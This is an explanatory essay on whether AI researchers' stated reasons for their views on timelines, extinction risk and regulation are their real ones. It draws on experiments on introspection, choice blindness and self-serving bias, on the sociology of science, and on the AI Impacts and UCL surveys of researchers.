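# How AI researchers and laboratory staff justify their views on timelines, risk and regulation, and whether the stated reasons are the real ones

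## What it means for a stated reason not to be the real one

People who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about when very capable systems will arrive, how dangerous they will be and what governments should do about them. Critics of every camp say that its members form their opinions because of money, standing, loyalty or habit, and find the arguments afterwards. Surveys, interviews, experiments, old forecasts and private papers can all provide evidence about such a claim, provided the critic first says exactly what the stated reason is supposed to differ from.

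Three terms recur throughout. A frontier laboratory is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A person's AI timelines are their estimates of when AI will reach some stated level of ability. For example, 58 percent of Anthropic's staff expect its model Claude to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #191* (2026). A person's p(doom) is their probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. It is less precise than it looks, because inside a laboratory 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

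The dispute over motives reached a wide public in September 2026. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the whole industry, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems act as their makers intend, wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10 percent. Axios reported that many observers saw this as either a blunder or calculated marketing shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing. Richard Seymour took the second view in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that insiders who talk of extinction mean that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

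Others suspected the reverse, that staff make too little of the danger. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) quotes Coxon as saying that people at OpenAI, his earlier employer, had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". An older essay, *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, offers the explanation that working long hours at a for-profit company, among colleagues on the same sort of pay, harms one's judgement of safety. Some insiders were dismissive when the BBC asked current and former staff of OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind about the September warnings, answering "Lol", according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*.

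### Five kinds of gap

A stated reason is the reason a person gives for a belief when asked, or when arguing for it. The basis of the belief is whatever produces and sustains it. The two can differ in at least five ways, and critics who say "that's not why they really think so" rarely say which they mean.

Insincerity is saying in public what one does not privately believe. The crudest version of the marketing charge is that researchers who warn of extinction are insincere, and that they think the risk is negligible and want to impress investors. If so, their public statements should differ from what they tell colleagues or write in memos. Leaks are the obvious place to look for such differences. Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It was similar to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal for oversight of advanced models, but weaker. This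 is the right kind of evidence, but it is hard to interpret. A company may circulate a weak draft because its public concern is insincere, or because it doubts that Congress would pass a strong one.

In motivated reasoning, a person weighs evidence in a way that favours the conclusion they want, usually without noticing, so their private and public views match. For example, an engineer whose shares will be worth a fortune if the next model ships on time might ask for more proof before accepting an alarming safety test than a reassuring one. The engineer isn't lying, and their private messages would show the same confidence they express in public. A sign of motivated reasoning is a belief that changes with what the person stands to gain. Two people might see the same test results and only the shareholder find them comforting, or one person's view might shift after they receive shares but before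 they see any new evidence.

Post-hoc rationalisation means constructing a reason for a belief one already holds, and mistaking that reason for the belief's cause. Possible examples include the answers given to the question of why anyone would build a technology they consider so dangerous. A syndicated article that NDTV carried in September 2026 lists three: the benefits outweigh the risk, nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, and a less responsible rival will build it anyway. A commenter who works at OpenAI, writing beneath the essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, confirms that people there do justify their work by saying that someone else would do it. Any of the three might be a person's true reason. One clue is the order of events, since an argument that somebody first heard a year after taking the job did not lead them to take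 it. Another is how they respond to a good rebuttal. Someone who relied on the argument will waver, while someone who was rationalising will produce a different argument for the same conclusion. Rationalisation differs from motivated reasoning, in which evidence still influences the belief and enough of it would change the person's mind, because the rationaliser's belief does not depend on the argument at all.

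Another possible real reason is deference, which means holding a belief because people you trust hold it. David Robinson, who led the team that wrote OpenAI's safety documentation, joined in 2023 as a sceptic of both the grand hopes and the grand fears about AI. He resigned three years later, no longer sure that the arguments for catastrophe were wrong. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* treats him as a rare reliable narrator but cautions that it is hard to work anywhere for three years without absorbing its assumptions. Working there also gave him evidence that outsiders lack, so his change of mind alone does not show whether he was deferring. If someone is deferring, their view should change when the trusted colleague's does, even if the colleague gives no new argument. Deference is often sensible, and it is how most people come to believe most of physics. But it makes the number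 of people who hold a view a misleading measure of support, because ten people who defer to one expert amount to one opinion.

The last kind of gap, the selection effect, occurs in groups. A pattern of belief can come from who joins, stays or answers, without anybody changing their mind. In a simple model from *Irresponsible Companies*, the true risk of a project is 10 percent, individual estimates scatter at random, and the company hires only people whose estimate is low enough for them to find the project acceptable. In an invented example, ten candidates estimate the risk at 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 15, 18 and 24 percent, an average of 10. If only those below 5 percent take the job, the staff's average is about 2.3 percent, even though they are all honest and have reasoned no worse than before. The OpenAI commenter calls selective hiring "very real", says that many people who fear extinction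 refuse to join, and adds that those who care a lot often leave under the stress. A company with a reputation for worrying about risk could select in the other direction. Detecting selection requires knowing what people thought before they were hired, and what those who declined or left thought. If beliefs instead change after people arrive, deference, motivated reasoning or ordinary learning is a more likely explanation.

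A single observation often fits nearly every explanation on the list. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that the more senior an AI developer is, the more concerned they are. Senior people may be more concerned because they have seen more, because they own more shares and gain more if their technology seems enormously powerful, because they have spent longer among believers, or because they belong to an early generation of recruits who were already worried.

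### The counterfactual test

All five cases raise the question of whether a person's belief would change if they stopped accepting the reason they give for it. If it would, that reason is the basis of the belief. Write *c* for a person's confidence in some claim, and *c′* for the confidence they would have if they stopped accepting reason R while everything else stayed the same. The difference *c* − *c′* measures how much R contributes. If somebody's p(doom) is 20 percent, and it would still be 20 percent after they became convinced that AI systems cannot deceive their overseers, then fear of deception does not contribute to their estimate, however often they mention it.

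Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has offered a counterfactual of this kind about himself. According to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech site SMARTmania, he said in a filmed interview that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. This is more useful than a bare reason because he specifies what would have to change. But he is still predicting his own behaviour, and psychologists have grounds to doubt how well people do that.

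The test can fail in two known ways. If a belief rests on two reasons, either of which would be enough, removing just one leaves the belief unchanged. Unless the experimenter removes both together, the test will wrongly suggest that neither had any influence. And if the belief has an underlying motive, removing one argument may only prompt the person to find another, which then supports the belief even though it played no part in it before.

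One can also apply the test to the motive instead of the argument, by asking whether people would still hold the belief without the money. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) does this by looking first at experts without company ties. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. It also notes that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was debating the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, before either Anthropic or OpenAI existed.

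Both comparisons are strong evidence against the idea that company money created the worry. They are weaker evidence about what sustains it now, since someone may form a view for one reason and keep it years later for another. The survey also has a selection problem, because only about a tenth of the researchers contacted replied, as SMARTmania notes. Alexander also counts Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, as an independent voice, although Hinton worked at Google until 2023.

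### Why a motive does not make a belief false

If the test shows that a researcher's fear of AI does depend on their salary, it does not follow that AI is safe. Inferring that a belief is false because it has a discreditable origin is the genetic fallacy. The danger posed by a machine depends on the machine, whatever the researcher's motives, and people with a stake in a conclusion are sometimes right about it.

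Several commentators in September separated the question of AI companies' motives from the question of whether their warnings deserve attention. Casey Newton, who discloses at the top of his column that his fiancé works at Anthropic, conceded in *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026) that it is reasonable to accuse AI companies of marketing, shifting blame and seeking rules that suit them, but he argued for taking their warnings seriously anyway. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* criticizes researchers' habit of exchanging estimates of the probability of extinction, and is equally wary of critics who reflexively reply that the companies are just trying to scare people.

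A motive does affect how much weight a person's word deserves. A warning is evidence of danger to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to give it if the danger were real than if it were not. To use invented figures, a listener might start with a 10 percent belief that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. A disinterested expert would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.3 if it were not. The warning is three times as likely if the danger is real, so by Bayes' theorem the odds rise to 3 to 9, and the listener should move to 25 percent. If the expert were instead paid to warn, and would do so with probability 0.8 even if there were no danger, the ratio would fall from 3 to 1.125 and the listener should move only to about 11 percent. The payment removes nearly all the value of the testimony but is not evidence of safety, so a listener who drops below 10 percent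 because of it commits the genetic fallacy.

An expert's salary is a reason to discount their claims only when the listener has to take those claims on trust. It hardly matters if they publish an experiment that others can repeat, but it matters a good deal if they report a p(doom) based on years of impressions inside a company. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls such percentages guesswork, which is a separate criticism that would apply even if every speaker were honest and impartial.

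### Accusations that anyone can reverse

Almost everyone in the argument has something to gain from the position they hold. Current and former laboratory staff wrote in 2024 that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Barrabi, 2024), which gives the companies a motive to play danger down. They also have a motive to play it up. Serazio (2026) jokes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a technology that can end civilisation can surely deal with some office email. Playtech's *Creatorul Claude sugerează într-o reclamă că AI-ul ar putea ucide omenirea* describes an Anthropic advertisement that shows a cemetery. But Smith (2026) argues in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* that telling customers the product may kill them is a hopeless way to sell it.

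The companies' critics are no more disinterested. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, asked for donations in *Help keep AI under human control*, and its website addressed the appeal especially to people who care about reducing catastrophic risks. Shapira's *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH* combined coverage of AI systems breaking into real companies with a donation drive for his show. Sceptics of AI risk also stand to gain. When Matsakis (2023) interviewed Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *The Princeton researchers calling out ‘AI snake oil’*, the two computer scientists, who are confident that AI poses no existential risk, had a popular newsletter and a forthcoming book called *AI Snake Oil*. Big Technology observes that even resigning in protest can lead to book deals and podcast appearances, but adds that this does not invalidate the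 warnings.

These facts show how easy it is to find a motive, not that any of these people reasons badly. The same motive can also account for opposite statements. In May 2026 Chris Olah of Anthropic spoke of a real possibility that AI would displace human labour on a very large scale, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought a jobs apocalypse unlikely, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Both companies sell AI models. If "they profit from AI" accounts for alarm and reassurance equally well, it can't explain why either man took the view he did.

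Serazio says the doom talk is part of the sell, "intentional or not". He may be right, but a warning can help a company's sales even if nobody gives it for that reason. To show that sales are the motive, an accuser has to name something that would be different if they were, and then check for it. The main kinds of evidence differ in which gaps between stated and real reasons they can expose.

| Evidence | Gap it can detect | What it leaves open |
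|---|---|---|
| Surveys across employers and career stages | Selection effects, if non-respondents do not differ much from respondents | Why any one person holds the belief |
| Interviews and fieldwork | Deference and rationalisation, through the order of events and who learned from whom | Whether a careful speaker is sincere |
| Experiments that rebut a stated reason | Rationalisation, when the reason falls and the belief stays | What does sustain the belief |
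| Forecasts with a date and a settled outcome | Motivated reasoning, when errors lean towards the forecaster's interest | Whether an honest shared mistake caused the lean |
| Acts at personal cost | Insincerity | Whether the sincere belief is well founded |
| Private documents | Insincerity | Motivated reasoning, since public and private views then agree |

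## What psychology and the sociology of science show about the reasons people give

Psychologists have long had evidence that people can be sincerely wrong about their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that when people explain a choice, they usually infer a plausible cause and report that, rather than finding the actual cause by introspection.

In one of the studies behind this claim, 52 passers-by in what looked like a consumer survey said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most almost four times as often as the left-most, perhaps because shoppers look from left to right and hold off deciding. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewers asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly, usually with a worried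 glance at the interviewer.

Nisbett and Wilson also retell an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and the task was to tie them together. The hardest solution was to hang a weight on one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked past, and they typically found the answer within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, said that he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Some participants had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that he knew to be useless. All of them said that the twirling had helped them and that the swinging cord had not.

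People also report influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns, and cut a passage about the baby's messy crib from some copies. Of those who read the passage, 86 percent said it had increased the emotional impact. Yet students whose copies lacked the passage were just as moved.

For AI researchers, the most important comparison is between people's accounts of their own reasons and outsiders' guesses. Nisbett and a colleague asked women to read a job application and rate the applicant. They varied five facts about her, such as whether she had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee at the interview. Other women, who never saw the application, guessed how each fact would influence someone's ratings. Their guesses closely matched what the readers said had influenced them, with correlations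 between 0.77 and 0.99. For ratings of intelligence, where everyone knows that academic credentials count, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98.

So people can be right about their reasons, but perhaps only by making the same guess a well-informed stranger would make. Suppose a researcher's p(doom) rises from 5 to 20 percent, and she says that a surprisingly capable new model changed her mind. Anyone could have guessed that answer, and she might give it whether or not it was true. If her estimate really rose because everyone she eats lunch with says 20 percent, that may never occur to her, because her colleagues' opinions don't seem like a reason to expect a catastrophe.

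Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged limits to their evidence. They had picked situations in which they expected people to go wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Also, something that tips a choice may not be its most important cause. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) goes further, calling their review of earlier research selective and arguing that participants' ideas of what the experimenter expected could explain the results. It also objects to the comparison with outsiders. This objection has some force, since two people may agree about a cause because both are right, as participants and outsiders nearly were about intelligence.

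A snap judgement of stockings is also very different from a view that someone has argued over for ten years. Unlike a shopper, a researcher may have old emails, talks and drafts that show what she thought and when. The experiments are a good reason to check her account against such records, but they don't justify assuming that it is false.

### Defending an answer one never gave

Nisbett and Wilson could show that a group was misreporting its reasons, but not which individuals were. Hall, Johansson and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden found a way to detect misreporting in individuals. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), they complained that nobody was continuing the earlier work and offered their own method, choice blindness, as the remedy. The experimenter secretly replaces the option a person chose with one they rejected, then asks them to explain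 their choice.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, first used photographs to test whether people notice when they are given something they did not choose. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 percent) at the time. The total was no more than 26 percent even when it included every suspicion they claimed later, and people did no better when the two faces looked quite different.

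Independent raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap, and found no difference between those that did and those that didn't. Some participants praised features that only the substituted face had, so those features can't have been the reason for their original choice. But other explanations preserved the original reason. One participant, holding a picture of a solemn woman, said she had chosen the woman for her smile.

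Because few people care much which of two strangers is prettier, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg next tested moral and political opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated controversies then in the Swedish news, such as government surveillance of email. As each participant turned the pages, a lightly glued slip of paper came away from the form and exposed reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked participants to explain their answers.

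Participants noticed about half the reversals, counting those they claimed only afterwards to have found odd. But 69 percent accepted at least one reversal, and 53 percent argued for the opposite of their original answer clearly enough that three independent raters all read it that way. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing reversals. Participants missed 31 percent of reversals even when they had marked the very end of the scale.

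These results suggest that a fluent argument for a belief is weak evidence that the argument produced the belief. Many participants could defend either side within minutes, apparently without noticing that they had switched. It is less clear what the results show about the opinions participants started with. Someone may have had good reasons for opposing surveillance, then seen a form in their own handwriting, assumed they had meant what it said and tried to explain it. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that the original attitudes weren't real, and they suggest that the results may partly reflect a useful openness to other views.

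Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that others have replicated the effect across a variety of domains. But in the Swedish survey, politically active people caught more reversals when the statements concerned current controversies than when they concerned abstract principles. A researcher who has debated AI timelines for years is in a similar position, and would probably notice if somebody changed 2030 to 2060 on her form. An engineer who picked a p(doom) when a colleague asked for one at a party might well miss such a change and give reasons for the wrong number.

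### What happens when a coin decides your side

Nobody stood to gain from preferring the stockings on the right, so these experiments can't show that interests change beliefs. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) tested this by giving 98 business students a stake in a motorcyclist's $100,000 lawsuit against a driver over a road accident.

The experimenters randomly assigned each student to be plaintiff or defendant. Both sides read the same 27 pages of testimony and knew that the other side had read them too. Before bargaining, each student wrote down what settlement would be fair and guessed what a judge had awarded after reading the same file. A good guess earned money or points towards a grade. Each pair then had 30 minutes to settle, with legal fees added every five minutes. If they failed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

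Among pairs who received no further help, plaintiffs expected the judge to award $21,783 more on average than defendants did, and 35 percent of these pairs failed to settle. Across the whole experiment, the two sides' expectations differed by $6,562 in pairs that settled and by $41,800 in pairs that did not.

This design isolates the effect of people's interests better than any other in the literature on stated and real reasons, because chance decides who has which interest. Laboratory staff may differ from outsiders through selection, or because of what they see at work. Apart from their roles, the plaintiffs and defendants differed only by chance, so their disagreement must come from the role. Exaggerating on purpose would also have reduced a student's reward for accuracy, which makes motivated reasoning a much more likely explanation than insincerity.

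The students with the most inflated expectations may simply have been stubborn people who would have failed to settle anyway. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) reports an earlier version of the experiment that addressed this by varying only when people learned their side. As Autor (2006) describes the design in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, some participants learned their role before they read the case, while others read it, judged what was fair and predicted the award before learning theirs. Everyone knew their role by the time they bargained, so any difference in how often the two groups settled had to come from reading the evidence with a side in mind.

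*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviewed these experiments and concluded that the bias causes negotiations to fail and that it comes from evaluating information selectively. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the timing experiment on computers and again found that people settled less often when they knew their side before reading. The effect was substantially smaller than in the original, so the direction of the bias is better established than its size.

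The timing result partly supports a common defence of people who worried about AI before anyone paid them to. Dario Amodei, who discussed the danger before Anthropic existed, resembles a participant who read the file before learning his role. But since 2021 he has read new evidence as the head of an AI company, and the experiment gives no reason to think that forming an opinion early keeps a person from reading later evidence selectively.

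AI researchers might hope that expertise or good intentions would protect them. The evidence is discouraging:

- In *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995), the only people who were over-optimistic about the outcome were those whose assigned role matched their long experience.
- Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, describe an unpublished study in which people investigated a cheating case on behalf of either a university or the accused student. Their judgements leaned towards their own side even though the experimenters had told them to be fair and objective.
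- Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, found that background information about a dispute made self-serving judgements of fairness worse.
- Babcock and colleagues report that warning people about the bias achieved nothing. They expected their opponents to show it and thought that they themselves were immune.

One remedy did work. When Babcock and colleagues told students to write down the weaknesses in their own case, the difference between the two sides' predictions fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35 percent to 4 percent. The experiment had only 49 pairs, so these figures are rough. Still, a laboratory could easily try the exercise by having half of a group of staff write down the best objections to their own view of AI risk before giving a probability, while the other half gives a probability straight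 away.

The students are an imperfect model of laboratory staff. Spamann (2024) notes that parties to a dispute and their advocates have distinct roles, which might set off different psychological processes. An employee who owns shares in an AI company and also speaks for it in public partly fills both roles. The bias is also an average, and people may differ a good deal in how prone they are to it, so it cannot show that a particular employee is biased. Stark and Milyavsky set out to study these individual differences by assigning 468 law students to opposite sides of a personal injury case.

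A role affects what a person looks for as well as what they want. The plaintiff wants a large award, but he also reads the file looking for whatever a plaintiff would need to prove, and the experiments don't separate the effects of the two. In AI, somebody whose job is to find dangerous behaviour in models might come to expect a lot of it without wanting to find any, and somebody whose job is to make products work might come to expect success.

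### Why wishes don't simply win

The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people who want to reach a conclusion still have to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. On her account, their wish influences which memories come to mind, which rules of inference seem appropriate and how hard they look for flaws in unwelcome evidence. If they still can't defend the conclusion, they give it up. They feel objective throughout because the process resembles an honest inquiry.

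In a 1987 experiment by Kunda, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little. Among men, whom the claim did not concern, coffee drinking made no such difference.

Kunda's theory predicts that motives influence beliefs most where the evidence leaves the most room for interpretation. An employee can hardly misjudge how a model scored on a test last week, since anyone can look it up. In estimating p(doom), however, the same employee can reasonably compare AI to nuclear weapons or to electricity, trust or distrust long chains of argument, and treat the absence of disaster so far as reassuring or irrelevant. If money or loyalty biases laboratory staff, the bias should be much larger in their estimates of extinction risk than in their forecasts for next month. It should also shrink as hard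 evidence accumulates, because the unwanted conclusion eventually becomes the only one they can defend.

This makes motivated reasoning harder to detect than its critics often suppose. A person reasoning in the way Kunda describes will, like an honest person, have good arguments, concede some points to the other side and sometimes change their mind.

### Honest people who draw apart

The main objection to research on motivated reasoning is that people who merely start from different beliefs can look as if they have different motives. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made this argument in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020). In a typical study, Democrats and Republicans evaluate the same evidence and disagree about how good it is. But they already held different beliefs about the subject, and it is reasonable to be more suspicious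 of a result that contradicts what one has grounds to believe, just as a chemist would check the scales if they showed that a sample had doubled in weight overnight.

The arithmetic shows how far apart two entirely honest people can move. Suppose that a sceptic thinks there is a 1 percent chance that advanced AI will escape human control, and a worried colleague thinks there is a 20 percent chance. Both read about an experiment, and both agree that its result is five times likelier if the risk is real than if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, each should multiply their odds by five:

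- The sceptic's odds go from 1 to 99 to 5 to 99, which is a probability of about 5 percent.
- The worried colleague's odds go from 1 to 4 to 5 to 4, which is about 56 percent.

The sceptic and the worried colleague began 19 percentage points apart and are now about 51 points apart, although they read the same evidence and agreed completely on how strong it was. The worried colleague may think the sceptic hardly reacted, while the sceptic sees someone who went from "probably not" to "probably" because of one experiment. Each might wonder what is wrong with the other, although neither has done anything wrong.

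Differences in trust can divide people even more. If a third person believes that the company behind the experiment would have arranged an alarming result whatever the truth, the result is almost no evidence to them. Given that belief, they are reasoning correctly when they ignore a result that shifted everyone else's views.

A related claim is that clever people are especially good at deceiving themselves. Much of the support for it comes from an experiment on "motivated numeracy" by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who gave American adults a small table of figures that was easy to misread. Some were told the figures were about a skin cream, and others that the same figures were about gun control and crime. On gun control, people were more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics, and this tendency was strongest among the people best with numbers.

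If that were generally true, the intelligence of AI researchers would be a reason to trust them less. But it has not held up well. In a preregistered replication, Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) did not find that numerate people were more biased. Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative sample of Americans. These results remove the main experimental reason for thinking that brilliant people are more prone to motivated reasoning than everybody else, though they don't show that it doesn't exist.

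The objection from prior beliefs is weak against the bargaining experiments, because assigning people to sides at random gives both sides the same prior beliefs on average. It is much stronger against comparisons between groups who chose their own jobs, such as company and university researchers. Even there, it doesn't rule out bias, because a motive may have helped to produce the 1 percent and 20 percent estimates years earlier. A critic who wants to test for motive could ask people, before an experiment is run, how likely each result would be if the risk were real and how likely if it weren't. If people revised those figures after seeing the result, always in the direction that suited them, that would suggest a motive.

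### How scientists account for themselves and each other

Sociologists have mostly studied when and to whom people give reasons, rather than what goes on in their heads. C. Wright Mills argued in *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive* (1940) that people state motives mainly when somebody questions what they are doing, and that they choose motives their audience will accept. Those motives differ from group to group. A banker can tell other bankers that he took a job for the money, but a bishop would probably not accept that reason from a priest.

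Applied to AI, Mills's theory predicts that colleagues will come to use the same few phrases, and that the same person will give different reasons to different audiences. An executive might talk to customers about curing diseases, to senators about competition with China and to new recruits about safety. This alone doesn't make the executive insincere, because all three reasons may be real. The theory also predicts that when an old justification stops being acceptable, everybody will change their reasons at about the same time, rather than one by one as each person meets a new argument.

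Mills thought that the motives people state can also affect what they do. People often ask themselves how they would answer a challenge, and they drop plans for which they have no acceptable answer. A company that has told its staff for years that it builds powerful AI for safety's sake may find it awkward to cut the safety team, even if safety was never the founders' main reason. In that case, a stated reason that began as a rationalisation now helps sustain the company's conduct.

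Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay interviewed biochemists who disagreed about how cells store energy, and described what they found in *Opening Pandora's Box* (1984). The scientists said that experiments had led them to their own views, but they attributed their opponents' disagreement to strong personalities, prejudice, careers built on a favourite theory and failure to understand the work. Scientists on both sides did this, so an outsider couldn't use these explanations to tell who was right.

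The same habit is easy to find among people who argue about AI. Coxon's complaint about his former colleagues at OpenAI and Seymour's about self-important insiders both explain other people's views by their psychology. Gilbert and Mulkay's finding predicts that worried researchers will say they followed the arguments and sceptics are in denial or financially motivated, while sceptics will say they understand how the systems work and the worried have read too much science fiction. Accusations of hidden motives are therefore weak evidence, because people make them whether or not they are true. It is more informative when a researcher admits that she might be worried partly because all her friends are, since scientists usually keep that kind of explanation for the other side.

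Donald MacKenzie's idea of the "certainty trough" comes from *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance systems. The engineers who built and tested the systems knew their weak points and had doubts about their accuracy. Officials and officers who were committed to the missiles but hadn't built them were much more confident. Outsiders who opposed the missiles, or who favoured a rival weapon, had strong doubts. The trough is the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work.

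In an AI company, the people who run safety tests would correspond to the engineers in MacKenzie's theory. They know that a small change in a test's wording can easily alter the result, so the theory predicts that they will be less sure of what the tests prove than the executives, investors and officials who read the summaries. It doesn't predict who will be most worried, because a person can be very certain that a danger is real. The claim by Anthropic's Samuel Marks that senior developers are more concerned is therefore not evidence for or against the theory.

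MacKenzie meant his curve as a sketch, and it doesn't fit every field. Myanna Lahsen, who did fieldwork among climate scientists, argued in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) that people who build climate models can become so attached to them that they overlook flaws that some users notice. Engineers who work with a language model every day may do the same. Testing this would require asking builders, managers, customers and critics the same question about the same system, and recording how confident each is in the answer.

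## Surveys of AI researchers and what their answers reveal

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, has put nearly the same questions to AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its surveys reach thousands of people whom journalists are unlikely to interview, which makes them a useful check on the impression that a few famous worriers and sceptics give of the field.

The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, is the best documented. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues looked up everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and emailed 18,459 working addresses. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people, or 15 percent, answered.

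Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median respondent gave 5 percent to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and 38 percent of respondents gave it at least 10 percent. Yet 68 percent thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one. When asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35 percent chose a slower pace, 39 percent a faster one and 27 percent the current pace.

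Seniority had little effect on the probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes. For the field as a whole, this counts against the claim by Anthropic's Samuel Marks that concern rises with seniority, though he may still be right about the frontier laboratories.

The results of the 2024 survey were published in September 2026, 21 months after respondents answered. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls it the largest of its time, although AI Impacts' 2023 survey was larger. Asked for the probability of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, 1,489 respondents gave a median answer of 10 percent and a mean of 18 percent, according to SMARTmania. The medians in 2023 were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, so researchers may have become more worried. Because the answers date from 2024, they can't show how anyone reacted to the events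 of summer 2026.

### Three percent or half

A survey from University College London (UCL) seems to contradict AI Impacts. In summer 2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to a large online archive. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) analyses 4,260 replies. The researchers asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", instead of asking for predictions, and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Malicious use came first with 11 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Only 3 percent named existential risk, meaning a catastrophe such as human extinction.

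The two surveys support different headlines, one that around half of AI researchers see a serious chance of extinction and the other that hardly any of them worry about it, but both can be true of the same people. A researcher might think there is a 10 percent chance that AI ends in catastrophe decades from now and still worry most about fake videos, because she sees one every week. Grace and colleagues' respondents combined the two in this way. 86 percent of them said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than said so of any of the other ten scenarios.

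The figure of 3 percent also depends on how one sorts the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues had separate categories for "alignment and control" (4 percent), "advanced AI" (2 percent), unspecified worries about safety (1.6 percent) and disempowerment (1 percent). As an example of disempowerment, they give the worry that humans will eventually lose power as AI systems become more capable, which AI Impacts would have counted together with extinction. Because one answer could fall into up to three categories, the five add up to at most 12 percent, still a small minority. The UCL survey is good evidence that few researchers put such dangers first, but we can infer little from it about how many think the dangers are real.

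O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, masks their uncertainty and disagreement, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics, Grace concedes that the forecasts are unreliable but defends collecting them, arguing that even rough guesses are enough to refute the old claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried. Grace adds that governments also rely on guesses, openly or not, when they decide whether to hurry or restrain a technology.

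The complaint that probabilities hide uncertainty is partly right, because a percentage looks more reliable than it is when answers change with the wording of the question. But probabilities can also show uncertainty that a question about one's biggest worry can't. In 2023, 64 percent of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

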